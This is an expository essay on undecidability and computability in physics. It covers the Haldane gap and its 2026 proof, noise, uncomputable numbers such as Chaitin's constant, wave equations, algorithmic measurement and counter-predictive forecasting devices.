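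Tachikawa also considers the argument about finite systems mistaken, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of particles. A spin-1 particle has three levels, so a ring of 12 has 3¹², or 531,441, states, which a computer can handle. A ring of 72 has about 2.3 × 10³⁴. The disagreement seems to be more about what "can calculate" means than about the facts. Ippoliti and Caprara are right that a suitable program exists, but, as Tachikawa says, nobody could run it for a large system. Tachikawa argues more convincingly that a philosophical analysis has to address what "possible" means for a calculation that is impossible in practice.

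A cleverer method might avoid going through all the states, and physicists have found one for many materials. But an adaptation of Turing's argument shows that some finite problems have no fast solution. One example is whether a program halts within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the combined length in bits of the program and its input. We can always find out by running the program for that long. Suppose that a program H could answer every such question in far fewer steps. We could then write a program C that takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program, given its own text, halts within 2ⁿ steps. C loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops at once if H outputs "no".

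When C is given its own text as input, it never stops if H outputs "yes". If H outputs "no", C stops soon after H finishes, well within the limit. H is wrong either way, so no method that works in every case can be much faster than running the program. For a program and input of 300 bits, that can take about 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than any computer could carry out.

Models that contain a computer often have this difficulty too. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 about estimating the lowest energy per particle of one fixed quantum material. Estimating this energy to more and more digits is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, and by the argument about C, some of those problems do need exponential time.

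For other finite problems, the evidence of difficulty is weaker. One is checking whether a compact description of a quantum state, of a kind physicists use in simulations, is valid for a given number of particles. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of puzzles and scheduling problems. Nobody has found such methods or proved that none exist. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would imply that some of these problems take exponential time, but OpenAI has announced a disproof of it (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, 2026).

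Such results, like the undecidability theorems, concern worst cases. A physicist studying a particular material may need only a few minutes of computation on a laptop.

### How physicists came to know the Haldane gap

Duncan Haldane's conjecture is also about an infinite-size limit, but physicists had good evidence for it long before there was a proof. In 1983 he approximated a long chain of magnetic particles by a continuous field and predicted that the chain has a gap if the particles' spin is a whole number, but not if it is 1/2 or 3/2. This surprised many physicists, who knew that the spin-1/2 chain has no gap and expected the other chains to behave the same way.

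In 1986 William Buyers and colleagues reported evidence of the gap from neutron scattering. They used a crystal of caesium, nickel and chlorine in which the nickel ions have spin 1 and form nearly isolated chains. A neutron passing through such a crystal can transfer some of its energy to a chain, but if the chain has a gap, the amount transferred can't be smaller than the gap. Theorists calculated the gap numerically as about 0.4105 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. In 1987 Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved that a closely related chain, with one extra term in its interaction, has a gap.

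The undecidability theorem gives us no reason to expect that the gap would close in chains of a million particles, as it might in a material with a size-driven transition. The theorem shows that no single method can rule out such a change for every material, but physicists never had a guarantee that extrapolation always works. The materials in which extrapolation fails have levels and interactions designed to store a long pattern or a computation. Haldane's particles have three levels each, and one short formula describes their interactions. This does not prove that the gap stays open, because simple rules can also produce complicated behaviour, as the Game of Life shows.

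A better reason for confidence was that the kinds of evidence had different weaknesses. The numerical calculations were precise but covered limited lengths or relied on approximations. Haldane's argument was approximate but applied specifically to long chains. The crystals contained chains much longer than any that a computer could treat exactly, although those chains had impurities and were not quite isolated. A change at some large size would have had to go undetected by all three, so the theorem hardly weakens the evidence.

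Tasaki (2026) explains in *On the uniqueness of translation-invariant ground states* that one of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 proves the standard form of the conjecture for closed rings with an even number of particles. The proof uses calculations on small rings and shows that they control all larger ones, which extrapolation alone can't do.

Lu (2026), in *Bridging Gaps with Tensor Networks*, gives a clear account of how it works. At a given temperature, a ring has some probability of being in each of its energy states. Let w₀ and w₁ be the probabilities of the lowest state and the next one. If Δ is the gap and β is one divided by the temperature, in suitable units, then

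w₁/w₀ = e^(−βΔ).

So if the lowest state is much more probable than all the others at some temperature, the gap can't be too small. For example, if the lowest state has a probability of at least 0.97 when β is 784, then w₁ is at most 0.03. The gap is therefore at least ln(0.97/0.03)/784, or about 0.0044.

To reach longer rings, the proof repeatedly doubles both β and the length. Doubling β squares each state's probability, and we then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the lowest state had probability 0.99 and one other state had 0.01, they would now have about 0.9999 and 0.0001. Doubling the length does the same to a second set of numbers, which describe how we build up the ring piece by piece. These numbers behave like probabilities because a mirror symmetry in the interaction, called reflection positivity, ensures that none of them is negative.

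The two sets are linked, so we can use each to control the other. Once the unwanted share in both is at most a small number ε, it is at most 5ε² after the next doubling. A bound of 0.01 becomes 0.0005 and then 0.00000125. The logarithm of this share roughly doubles each time, as does β, so the lower bound on the gap doesn't shrink as the ring grows. A separate step covers the even lengths between the doublings.

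The proof starts from a ring of 36 particles. Such a ring has about 10¹⁷ states, so OpenAI's proof bounds the necessary quantities using rings of 4 to 12 particles and an approximate state for a ring of 72. The unwanted shares are then at most 0.048 and 0.182. Six doublings bring both below 0.01, at a length of 2,304. The original proof then gives a gap of more than 0.0038 for every longer even ring. Lu used the calculations more efficiently and proved that the gap is larger than 0.0729 for every even ring of at least 36 particles.

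A computer has checked Lu's general argument in the proof language Lean. The Lean proof takes some of the bounds on the short rings as assumptions, which Lu verified separately in exact arithmetic. The same method gave gaps for seven other chains and ladders of particles. The undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for every material, and this one depends on reflection positivity, which not every material has.

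We still need the other evidence alongside the proof. The proof's bound is less than a fifth of the calculated gap, so we rely on numerical work for the value of 0.41. The proof also describes perfectly isolated chains, whereas the chains in real crystals interact slightly, and the energy of their particles often depends on which way their spins point. *A uniform Haldane gap bound for the spin-1 Heisenberg chain* (2026) extends the result to chains where this dependence is moderate. Tasaki used OpenAI's methods to prove that the infinite chain has only one lowest-energy state that looks the same at every position, but left open whether it also has lowest-energy states that vary from one position to another.

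### What noise changes

Noise can make an undecidable problem decidable, just as random measurement error makes Bayesian updating computable. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues describe an example from the games behind Tsirelson's problem. No algorithm can estimate, for every such game, the players' best chance of winning if they may share any entangled state. A series of papers that ended in 2023 considered players who share as many copies as they want of one state, with a fixed amount of noise in each copy. An algorithm can then estimate this chance, because we can calculate how many copies are enough. The algorithm may still take an enormous amount of time.

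Noise also limits Moore's ball. Each base-3 digit of the ball's position stores one symbol of the tape. If vibrations shift the ball by a billionth of the width of the box, they spoil every digit after about the nineteenth, since 3¹⁹ is slightly more than a billion. Each coordinate can then reliably store only about 19 symbols, but a universal Turing machine needs an unlimited tape.

But noise doesn't always prevent long computations. Unlike Moore's ball, ordinary computers have redundancy. Engineers represent each bit with many electrons and add ways to correct mistakes, so computers run for years without an error even though their parts are noisy.

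Size-driven transitions also survive some noise. Bausch and colleagues calculated how cold a sample smaller than the threshold size must be to look classical, apart from errors of about one in a million. For nine levels, the limit is 0.02 times the interaction strength. If that strength corresponded to 100 kelvin, the sample would have to be colder than 2 kelvin, which many laboratories can reach. For ten levels, the limit would be about 0.0006 kelvin, which is much harder to reach. For the materials with repeating patterns, they also proved that an infinite sample approaches the toric code as it gets colder. Small samples and the infinite-size limit can therefore disagree above absolute zero too.

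Nobody knows how much undecidability remains at ordinary temperatures. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues list as an open problem whether an algorithm can take the interactions and temperature of any material and determine whether the correlation between its particles falls off exponentially with distance. They ask the same about materials with small random differences in their interactions.

### Predictable descriptions of unpredictable systems

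Scientists often don't need to know what each particle does, and a coarser description can be predictable even when the details are not. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in 2004 for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are on or off and change at each step according to a fixed rule. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single symbol, and looked for a rule that updates the symbols without using the individual cells.

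One simple rule turns a cell on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, and otherwise turns it off. After two steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells two places away was on at the start, because the cell's own starting state affects both neighbours and its effects cancel out. So if we look only at every second cell and every second step, we see the same rule again. By repeating this argument, we can work out a cell's state after 1,024 steps from the starting states of two cells, the ones 1,024 places away on either side.

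That rule is easy to predict anyway. But Israeli and Goldenfeld also found coarse descriptions with simple behaviour for rule 110, which can carry out any computation. So we can answer some questions about rule 110 while ignoring most of the details. We can't use the coarse description to find out whether a computation in the cells will ever finish, because it leaves out the information we would need. Similarly, we may be unable to find out whether Moore's ball ever leaves its box, but if the mirrors are perfect, we know its speed will never change.

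This helps only when the question concerns a property that the coarse description keeps. The spectral gap is already a large-scale property, and so is a material's magnetisation, which Mile Gu and colleagues proved uncomputable in 2009 for some grids of simple magnets. Renormalisation is physicists' standard procedure for moving to coarser and coarser descriptions of a material. According to Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Watson, Emilio Onorati and Cubitt shows that for some materials, the sequence of descriptions this procedure produces is uncomputably complicated.

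## Numbers a theory defines but no program can compute

The undecidable questions about materials and fluids have yes-or-no answers, but most predictions in physics are numbers. A theory could define a number exactly even though no program can calculate it to every requested accuracy. If physicists could measure such a number, they could learn something from an experiment that they could not learn from any calculation.

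### Measurable and computable numbers

In *Computability and Physical Theories*, Geroch and Hartle (1986) compared computing a number with measuring it. A number is computable if a program, given any allowed error, can print a fraction within that error of the number. They call a number measurable if a technician with written instructions and raw materials can do the same by experiment. For example, π is measurable in a theory with Euclidean space and perfectly smooth solids, because the technician can turn a metal disk on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter.

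The technician's raw materials must be unprepared. Otherwise someone could supply two rods whose lengths have any chosen ratio, and every number would be measurable. Under this rule, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is measurable, but the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's is not.

Every computable number is measurable, since the instructions for measuring it can tell a technician to build a computer and run a program. Geroch and Hartle think the measurable numbers that familiar theories predict are also computable, because a computer can solve the equations numerically. Current theory leaves the values of constants such as the strength of the electric force to experiment, so it doesn't define numbers for them that we could try to compute.

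Their example of an uncomputable number, K, uses a numbered list of all programs with their inputs. In base 3, the nth digit of K after the point is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so a program that could calculate K to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. We can get rising estimates of K by running more and more programs for longer and adding 1/3ⁿ whenever the nth one halts. But we never know how close an estimate is, because the first program might halt only after an enormous number of steps, which would raise the estimate by 1/3.

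A number can also look uncomputable but be computable. Suppose we add 1/(3ⁿL) for each program that halts, where n is the program's position in a list of all programs and L is the number of steps it takes. We can calculate this sum to within a small error by running the first few programs for a thousand steps each. A program still running after that adds less than a thousandth of 1/3ⁿ, whether or not it ever halts.

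### An average over four-dimensional shapes

Geroch and Hartle suggested that one approach to quantum gravity might make uncomputable predictions. In this approach, each prediction is a weighted average over all possible four-dimensional shapes of space and time. To approximate the average, we join n points in every possible way into four-dimensional counterparts of triangles. We discard the results that aren't proper four-dimensional spaces and remove duplicates, so that each shape counts once. Then we average over the lengths of the edges and let n grow without limit.

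Removing the duplicates is difficult because no algorithm can determine whether any two such constructions have the same topology. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues remark that the infinity behind this undecidable problem enters naturally, since the theory already sums over infinitely many histories.

Geroch and Hartle acknowledged that this doesn't prove the predictions uncomputable. Another method might avoid the undecidable step, as one does for the sum with 1/L. Physicists might decide to count duplicates, or the correct theory might look quite different. For any single n there are finitely many constructions, so the problem arises only because n has to grow without limit.

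Physicists could still test a theory that predicted K. They would calculate the prediction to within 10%, compare it with a measurement, then try for 1%. Each new level of accuracy might require new mathematical ideas, so prediction "would never become routine", but Geroch and Hartle considered this an inconvenience and "far from a disaster". Hartle (2018), in *Essays*, still thought that "not that much would be changed". *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* adds that experimenters often need considerable ingenuity to improve a measurement anyway.

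This is reasonable for the first few digits, but ingenuity may not be enough for later ones. If the nth program never halts and ZFC can't prove this, nobody can derive the nth digit of K from ZFC. Physicists would need a new axiom. They could measure the digit instead, but without a prediction to compare it with, the measurement would not test the theory.

Measurements alone also couldn't show that a quantity equals K, because any finite string of K's initial digits also begins many computable numbers. Geroch and Hartle point out that experiments can't even establish that a procedure measures a definite number, since the results might stop converging at the next level of accuracy. Only a theory can guarantee that the results will keep converging.

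### Waves with an uncomputable future

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an uncomputable prediction in a much more familiar theory, the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound and light. They proved that a three-dimensional wave obeying this equation can have a computable shape at one moment and an uncomputable shape later.

On a one-dimensional string that starts at rest, this can't happen. The initial shape splits into two halves that travel in opposite directions, so the later height at any point is the average of two initial heights. In three dimensions, waves can also converge on a point. Suppose the initial height f depends only on the distance r from a centre, and the wave starts at rest and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time t is then

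f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. A program that can calculate the heights of f can't always calculate its slopes.

We can use this to make a wave produce Geroch and Hartle's number K. For each n, if the nth program halts at step k, we add to f the ripple

3⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ᵏ × sin(2ᵏ(r − 1)),

and we smoothly reduce the total to zero away from r = 1. A program that halts late adds only a very low ripple, so we can calculate f to any accuracy by running finitely many programs for a limited time. But the ripple's slope at r = 1 is 3⁻ⁿ, however late the program halts. These slopes add up to K, and f itself is zero at r = 1, so the height at the centre at time 1 is exactly K. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) uses a published example of the same kind, in which the wave's height is uncomputable at the origin at time 2π.

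*Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* explains when this can happen by applying a general theorem to waves. Under some technical conditions, a linear operation turns all computable inputs into computable outputs exactly when it is bounded, meaning it never enlarges an input by more than some fixed factor. Focusing is not bounded, because it enlarges the ripple above by a factor of 2ᵏ, and k can be any number.

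*The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (Weihrauch and Zhong, 1999) showed that the effect depends on how we describe the wave. If we give the program the slopes of the initial wave as well as its heights, it can calculate the later heights. It can also calculate the solution if we judge errors by averages over space instead of at exact points. Averaging is closer to what instruments do. A microphone responds to the pressure over its whole surface, where ripples much shorter than the microphone nearly cancel out. We can therefore calculate the reading of an ideal microphone of any fixed size, and K appears only at a single point.

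In *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Weihrauch (2000) considered whether someone could still build a computer from Pour-El and Richards's wave. To prepare the initial wave exactly, an experimenter would have to control infinitely many of its properties. The experimenter could instead prepare waves whose heights match it more and more closely, but the results need not converge, because a tiny error in height can be steep and grow large at the focus. If the slopes also matched more and more closely, the results would converge to the uncomputable answer, but no program can list the slopes to prepare. In the example above, the experimenter would already have to know K to give the initial wave the right slope. Weihrauch adds that Zhong proved a similar result for a single quantum particle, whose future state is computable from its initial state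 if we describe both suitably.

This reply seems convincing, at least for waves that someone prepares and measures with instruments of finite size. Calculating a wave may still take too long. According to *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026), even a one-dimensional wave can start from data we can calculate quickly and reach a height we can't calculate quickly, unless fast methods exist for a large class of counting problems.

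### A phase transition at Chaitin's constant

*Chaitin Phase Transition* (Purcell, Li and Cubitt, 2024) describes a model of a material in which an uncomputable number follows from the laws and doesn't have to be put into the initial state. The number is Chaitin's constant, Ω, the probability that a random program halts. We choose each bit of the program by tossing a coin, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so a halting program of n bits contributes 2⁻ⁿ to Ω.

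Suppose that only the programs 0, 110 and 1110 halt. Then Ω is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary. If we know only the first two bits, 0.10, we can find every halting program of up to two bits. We run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that halt. Once program 0 halts, the total is 1/2, which matches the two bits. If another program of one or two bits halted later, it would bring the total to at least 3/4, but a number that begins with 0.10 is less than 3/4, so no other program that short ever halts. In the same way, the first n bits of Ω settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits.

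Purcell and colleagues' material is a square grid of identical particles whose interactions include an adjustable number φ between 0 and 1. In the infinite-size limit, the material is gapless if φ is less than Ω and gapped otherwise. Apart from φ, all the numbers in the interactions are computable. This matters because adding an uncomputable number to a parameter of any ordinary material could trivially move its transition to an uncomputable point. Purcell and colleagues build a machine into the material that reads φ, calculates rising estimates of Ω, and halts if an estimate exceeds φ.

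With an infinite sample and perfect control of φ, an experimenter could read Ω one bit at a time. She would set φ to 1/2 and check for a gap, then try 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on.

The particles form squares of equal size, with a copy of the machine along the top edge of each. On a square with s particles along each side, the machine can test at most the first s programs, for s steps each. To determine the nth bit in every case, it has to test every halting program of up to n bits. The list has 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings before the first n-bit program, so if any n-bit program halts, s must be at least 2ⁿ. Each square lowers the energy by less than 4⁻ˢ units. The sample becomes gapless only when the total reduction reaches about one unit, which takes more than 4ˢ squares.

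| Bits of Ω | Particles along each side of a square (at least) | Particles in the sample (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32 | 2 × 10²² |
| 7 | 128 | 2 × 10⁸¹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 × 10⁶²² |

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so there aren't enough to read seven bits in this way.

These figures are minimums, because s must also be at least the number of steps that the slowest of these halting programs takes. The rules of a six-state Turing machine fit into about 58 bits. In a language that reads such rules directly, about 60 bits of Ω would therefore require squares large enough for Kropitz's machine to finish, and those squares would be far larger than any in the table.

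The experimenter might try to avoid the huge sample by measuring the energy of one square. In general, distinguishing two energies takes a time of about ħ/ΔE, where ΔE is the difference between them and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For seven bits, the difference is less than 10⁻⁷⁷ units. If one unit corresponds to a temperature of 100 kelvin, the measurement would take about 10⁶⁴ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Setting φ accurately enough for seven bits is easy by comparison, since an error of less than about one part in a hundred will usually do. But an error elsewhere in the interactions that added 10⁻⁷⁷ units to each square would cancel the effect.

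A finite sample also can't establish that φ is above Ω, because any gap the experimenter sees may only mean that the sample is too small. Larger samples therefore give her only rising lower estimates of Ω, which a program can produce too. The first bits are much easier to calculate than to measure. Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined the first 64 bits of Ω for one language, in which programs that short do very little.

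Proof can determine little more of Ω than calculation can. Purcell and colleagues note that any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list determines only finitely many bits of Ω. They also cite Robert Solovay's construction of a universal machine for which ZFC determines no bits at all. If we built that machine into the material, we couldn't even prove in ZFC whether the transition lies above or below φ = 1/2.

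### Experiments run by algorithms

Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009), in *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, replaced Geroch and Hartle's technician with a Turing machine. In their ideal experiment, the machine has to find an unknown mass μ between 0 and 1 in some unit. It fires a test mass m at about one metre per second towards μ, which is at rest. The test mass bounces back if it is lighter than μ and continues forward if it is heavier. The machine waits until the test mass passes one of two flags, one metre away on either side, then halves the range of possible masses and fires again. Each collision gives one binary digit of μ.

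The closer the two masses are in value, the more slowly the test mass moves after the collision. It takes (m + μ)/|m − μ| seconds to reach a flag. If μ is 0.7, a test mass of 0.5 takes 6 seconds. One that differs from μ by 0.0001 takes about four hours, and one that differs by a billionth takes about 44 years. If the masses are equal, the test mass stops and never reaches a flag, so the machine waits forever.

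Each further bit therefore takes at least about twice as long as the one before, and Beggs and colleagues conjecture that no realistic experiment can do better than exponential growth. They found exponential growth in standard ways of measuring distance, temperature and electrical resistance, among others. If the first bit took one second and the time doubled with each bit, the 60th would take about 18 billion years. When the test masses have a fixed random error, the machine can average over many collisions, but each further bit then takes about four times as many collisions.

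Beggs and colleagues also gave the machine a timetable, a computable limit on how long it may wait for each digit. For a mass chosen at random, some timetable almost certainly works. But for uncountably many masses, every timetable fails after finitely many digits. These masses have long runs of 0s or 1s in their binary digits. If μ in binary is 0.1 followed by a billion 0s and then a 1, it is so close to 1/2 that a test mass of 1/2 takes about 2^1,000,000,000 seconds to reach a flag. When the lengths of successive runs grow like the busy beaver numbers, no computable timetable allows enough time.

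This is a limit on reading digits, not on accuracy, although Beggs and colleagues compare it to an uncertainty principle. By their definition, a measurement fails if the machine runs out of time. But if the test mass m hasn't reached a flag after four hours, the two masses differ by no more than about 0.0001, so the machine could report m as its answer. It could measure every mass this way to within any allowed error, in a time we can calculate beforehand. Even a mass of exactly 1/2 fails their test. The machine can find that mass as accurately as we like, but it can never distinguish 0.1 (1/2 in binary) from 0.0111…1 with enough 1s.

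They also prove that a computer connected to the collider can solve some problems that no Turing machine can, if the unknown mass has suitable digits. If its mass were K, for instance, the experiment would slowly reveal which programs halt. But someone would have to supply this mass and know it was the right one, and Geroch and Hartle's rule about raw materials forbids supplying such a mass.

### Whether the digits exist

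The physicist Nicolas Gisin argues that no physical quantity has infinitely many digits. Almost every real number has an endless string of digits without a pattern and so contains infinite information, but he argues that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount. In 2019 he and Flavio Del Santo proposed replacing real numbers in classical physics with quantities whose first digits are definite and whose later digits have only a tendency to become 0 or 1 until they become definite over time.

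This would make classical physics indeterministic. Under the rule "multiply by 2 and drop the whole-number part", the 100th binary digit of the starting number determines whether the result after 99 steps is in the upper or lower half of the range. Physicists usually say this outcome was fixed from the start, but Gisin thinks it was open until the digit became definite.

No measurement can distinguish a digit that doesn't exist from one that is too small to detect. The best atomic clocks compare frequencies to about 18 decimal digits, and both views agree to that precision. Gisin's premise about information is plausible, but it isn't part of classical mechanics, so someone who accepts real numbers as a convenient idealisation needn't change any prediction.

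If Gisin is right, no mass could have K or a busy beaver pattern in its digits. His argument doesn't affect Ω in Purcell and colleagues' material, because that number comes from the interactions and the infinite-size limit, not from digits stored in a particle. If the later digits become definite by pure chance, the infinite sequence they form is almost certainly uncomputable. A given program matches the first n random bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Since we can number all the programs, the probability that any of them matches the whole sequence is also zero.

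### Random results from photons

Quantum measurements seem to produce such random sequences. In 2010 Tomasz Paterek and colleagues reported an experiment linking this randomness to logical independence. In a simple version, an unknown function f assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs, 0 and 1. A photon passes through a device that swaps horizontal and vertical polarisation if f(0) = 1, and swaps the two diagonal polarisations if f(1) = 1. A photon that enters horizontally polarised comes out horizontal if f(0) = 0 and vertical if f(0) = 1, so it carries one bit of information about f.

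If the experimenters measure whether the photon's polarisation is horizontal or vertical, they always get the same answer. If they measure its diagonal polarisation instead, the result is random. Paterek and colleagues treat "f(0) = 0" as an axiom that the photon encodes, and "f(1) = 0" as a statement independent of that axiom. In their experiments, measurements gave random results exactly when the corresponding statement was independent of the encoded axioms.

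The result has little to do with Gödel's theorem. "f(1) = 0" is independent of "f(0) = 0" because they concern different inputs, and adding one more axiom completes the system. Paterek and colleagues themselves said that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such systems. A photon of this kind can carry one bit, so it can't also determine the answer to a second, unrelated question.

In 2010 Cristian Calude and colleagues looked for signs of uncomputability in random bits by comparing long strings from quantum devices with strings from ordinary software and with the digits of π. Some statistical tests distinguished the quantum strings from the others, though a slight bias in a device can also cause such differences. In 2019 Calude, Alastair Abbott and others tried tests designed to be more sensitive to uncomputability, including one that used the bits to check whether numbers are prime. They found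 no strong advantage for the quantum bits, and some results were ambiguous.

No test could have settled the matter, because a program can store any finite string and print it as the start of a computable sequence. Uncomputability is a property of infinite sequences and doesn't depend on how they begin. An uncomputable sequence would still be uncomputable if we replaced its first billion bits with zeros. By Chaitin's theorem, no formal system can even prove that a long enough string has no much shorter description.

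The case for uncomputable quantum bits therefore rests on theory. If the bits are independent and fair, as quantum mechanics predicts, an endless sequence of them is uncomputable with probability 1. This doesn't make any of the theory's predictions uncomputable, because the theory predicts only the bits' probabilities.

Random bits also don't help programs compute what they otherwise couldn't. Suppose a program using fair random bits could answer every case of the halting problem correctly with probability at least two thirds. An ordinary program could then simulate it on all possible strings of random bits, of increasing length, until strings with more than half of the total probability gave the same answer. That answer would be correct, so the ordinary program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

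Pérez Castillo (2026), in *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, similarly assumes that for every reproducible laboratory procedure with fixed conditions and a rule for reporting results, some program would give the same reports. He grants that the assumption would fail if a reproducible experiment systematically did more than any Turing machine can. No finite set of reports could strictly refute it. But if a device kept giving correct answers about programs that nobody could analyse at the time, and later proofs kept confirming those answers, physicists would have inductive evidence that the device did something no known algorithm can do. They would still have to rule out an algorithm nobody had thought of.

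## What an observer inside the world cannot predict or measure

Even a device that solved the halting problem could not make some simple predictions. Suppose it has to forecast whether a lamp will light up red or green at noon, and must enter its forecast into the lamp a minute earlier. A circuit in the lamp turns on the green light if the forecast is red and the red light if the forecast is green, so every forecast is wrong. This holds whether the device deduced its forecast from axioms, estimated it from data or guessed, so we can't answer the argument by saying that science doesn't prove things.

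### A lamp that does the opposite

Philosophers call such a lamp a counter-predictive device. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that it is an ordinary machine that anyone could build or program.

The argument resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem, in which the program C does the opposite of what the supposed solver H outputs about it. Turing concluded that H can't exist, but the forecaster may exist and predict everything else very well. C also has to contain H, while the lamp only needs to receive the forecast.

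In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version closer to Turing's. His device works out the forecast from the same information instead of receiving it. A fast enough forecaster might finish when the device no longer has time to react, but extra speed doesn't help if the forecaster has to reveal the forecast at 11:59.

The lamp seems to conflict with determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence knowing all the forces and the positions of all things could calculate the whole future. If the world is deterministic, the lamp's colour at noon was fixed long ago, so such an intelligence should be able to forecast it.

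Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain why there is no conflict. Let P be the forecast and A the lamp's colour. The laws and the initial state already fix both, and the circuit ensures that A is not P. Requiring the forecast to be correct adds the condition P = A, and nothing guarantees that the world satisfies it. Suppose the forecaster enters "red" whenever it can't find a correct answer. The lamp will then be green, and everyone can know this in advance. The forecaster could even write "green" on hidden paper and be right, but it would be wrong if it entered "green" into the lamp.

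Determinism can be true even if no one can predict what will happen, because it is a claim about what the laws of nature fix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* similarly says that it doesn't matter whether any demon can predict what we will do.

Rummens and Cuypers think that a forecast that affects its own outcome can be correct only in exceptional cases. This seems too pessimistic. A lamp with two colours can respond to forecasts in four ways, and only one of them makes every forecast wrong:

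| How the lamp responds | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Always red | red |
| Always green | green |
| Same colour as the forecast | red and green |
| Opposite colour | none |

If the forecast is a number, there is often a value that remains correct after it is published. Suppose a high forecast makes a candidate's supporters complacent, so that a public forecast of x% leads to a result of (75 − x/4)%. A forecast of 64% would then lead to a result of 59%, but a forecast of 60% would be correct. In 1954 Herbert Simon used this idea to show that correct public forecasts of elections are possible if the result changes continuously with the forecast.

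The lamp can also defeat probabilistic forecasts, but only if it responds abruptly. If it turns red whenever the forecast chance of green is at least 50%, and turns green otherwise, every forecast is misleading. But if the actual chance of green falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as the forecast chance rises from 0% to 100%, some forecast in between is exactly right.

Ismael gives another reason why nobody inside the world could be Laplace's intelligence. What happens here in a year may depend on anything now happening within a light-year of us. But if we look at a place half a light-year away, we see what happened there six months ago. To predict what will happen here, we would have to know that nothing else is on its way to us, however many events we had observed.

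The paradox rules out a forecaster who can predict everything, but we can still easily predict a lamp in a well-shielded room if someone else enters the forecast and we know what it is. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) denies that the paradox shows a deterministic universe to be fundamentally unpredictable. This seems right, because the paradox excludes only a correct forecast that the forecaster must reveal to a device designed to falsify it.

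### Popper's predictor

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even classical physics is indeterministic. He meant that no machine inside the world could predict everything, including its own future, to any required precision.

Popper argued that a machine can't have complete, up-to-date information about itself. Svozil (2018), in *Undecidability everywhere?*, describes the difficulty as a regress. To predict itself completely, a machine would have to predict itself predicting itself, and so on. Popper named the difficulty after Laurence Sterne's character Tristram Shandy, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

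Despite the regress, a machine can describe itself. A program can contain its own text, and Svozil notes that a machine can hold a blueprint for building a copy of itself. The obstacle to complete self-prediction is time. If a computer simulates every step of its own next hour, including the simulation, and each simulated step takes at least one real step, it can't finish before the hour is over. Popper's argument excludes complete self-prediction, but not every prediction a machine might make about itself. For example, a computer can correctly print "I will print this line again in one minute" without simulating itself.

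Popper also used Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build the machine to display an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, which would be easy to predict. The axioms of arithmetic also settle what any computer will display at a given time.

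Takács goes further than Rummens and Cuypers in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* and concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself. Takács, like Popper, uses this term to mean predictability from inside the world, so the argument leaves open whether the laws and the present state fix the future.

### Models made of matter

The forecaster can't avoid affecting the lamp because its forecast is a physical event. Hawking relied on a similar fact in his second argument against a complete theory. "We are not angels, who view the universe from the outside," he said. Our models are part of the universe they describe, and storing them takes energy.

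To store information, we have to arrange particles. In quantum theory, a particle confined to a region has a minimum energy, and energy has mass. If we put too much mass in one place, it collapses into a black hole. Doubling the region's radius halves the minimum energy of a light particle and doubles the mass the region can contain before it collapses, so we can fit in about four times as many particles. This rough argument suggests that storage capacity grows with the region's surface area, not its volume. Jacob Bekenstein and Hawking found the same rule for the information in a black hole. A sphere with a radius of one metre can hold at most about 10⁷⁰ bits.

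Experiments haven't tested this limit, but it has strong theoretical support. It excludes some very detailed models. For example, listing the full quantum state of 300 two-level particles would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers. But the laws can still fit on a page, and we can leave out details that an experiment doesn't depend on. The limit restricts how much we can store at once, but it doesn't make any particular fact unknowable.

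Hawking also noted that a theory giving the wave function a value at every point of space assumes an infinite density of information. If he is right, physicists need a different theory. That theory might be easier to calculate with, since each region would have only finitely many distinguishable states.

Hawking's analogy with Gödel is much weaker. He said that because our models are part of the universe, a physical theory refers to itself, so we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. But a physics textbook consists of atoms that obey the laws printed in it, and this causes no difficulty. The sentence "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. Gödel's sentence G causes incompleteness because it is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof. The lamp's circuit contains a similar negation, but Hawking gives no reason to think physical theories do.

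### Measuring a system from inside

An observer inside the world also faces a limit on measuring its present state. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance.

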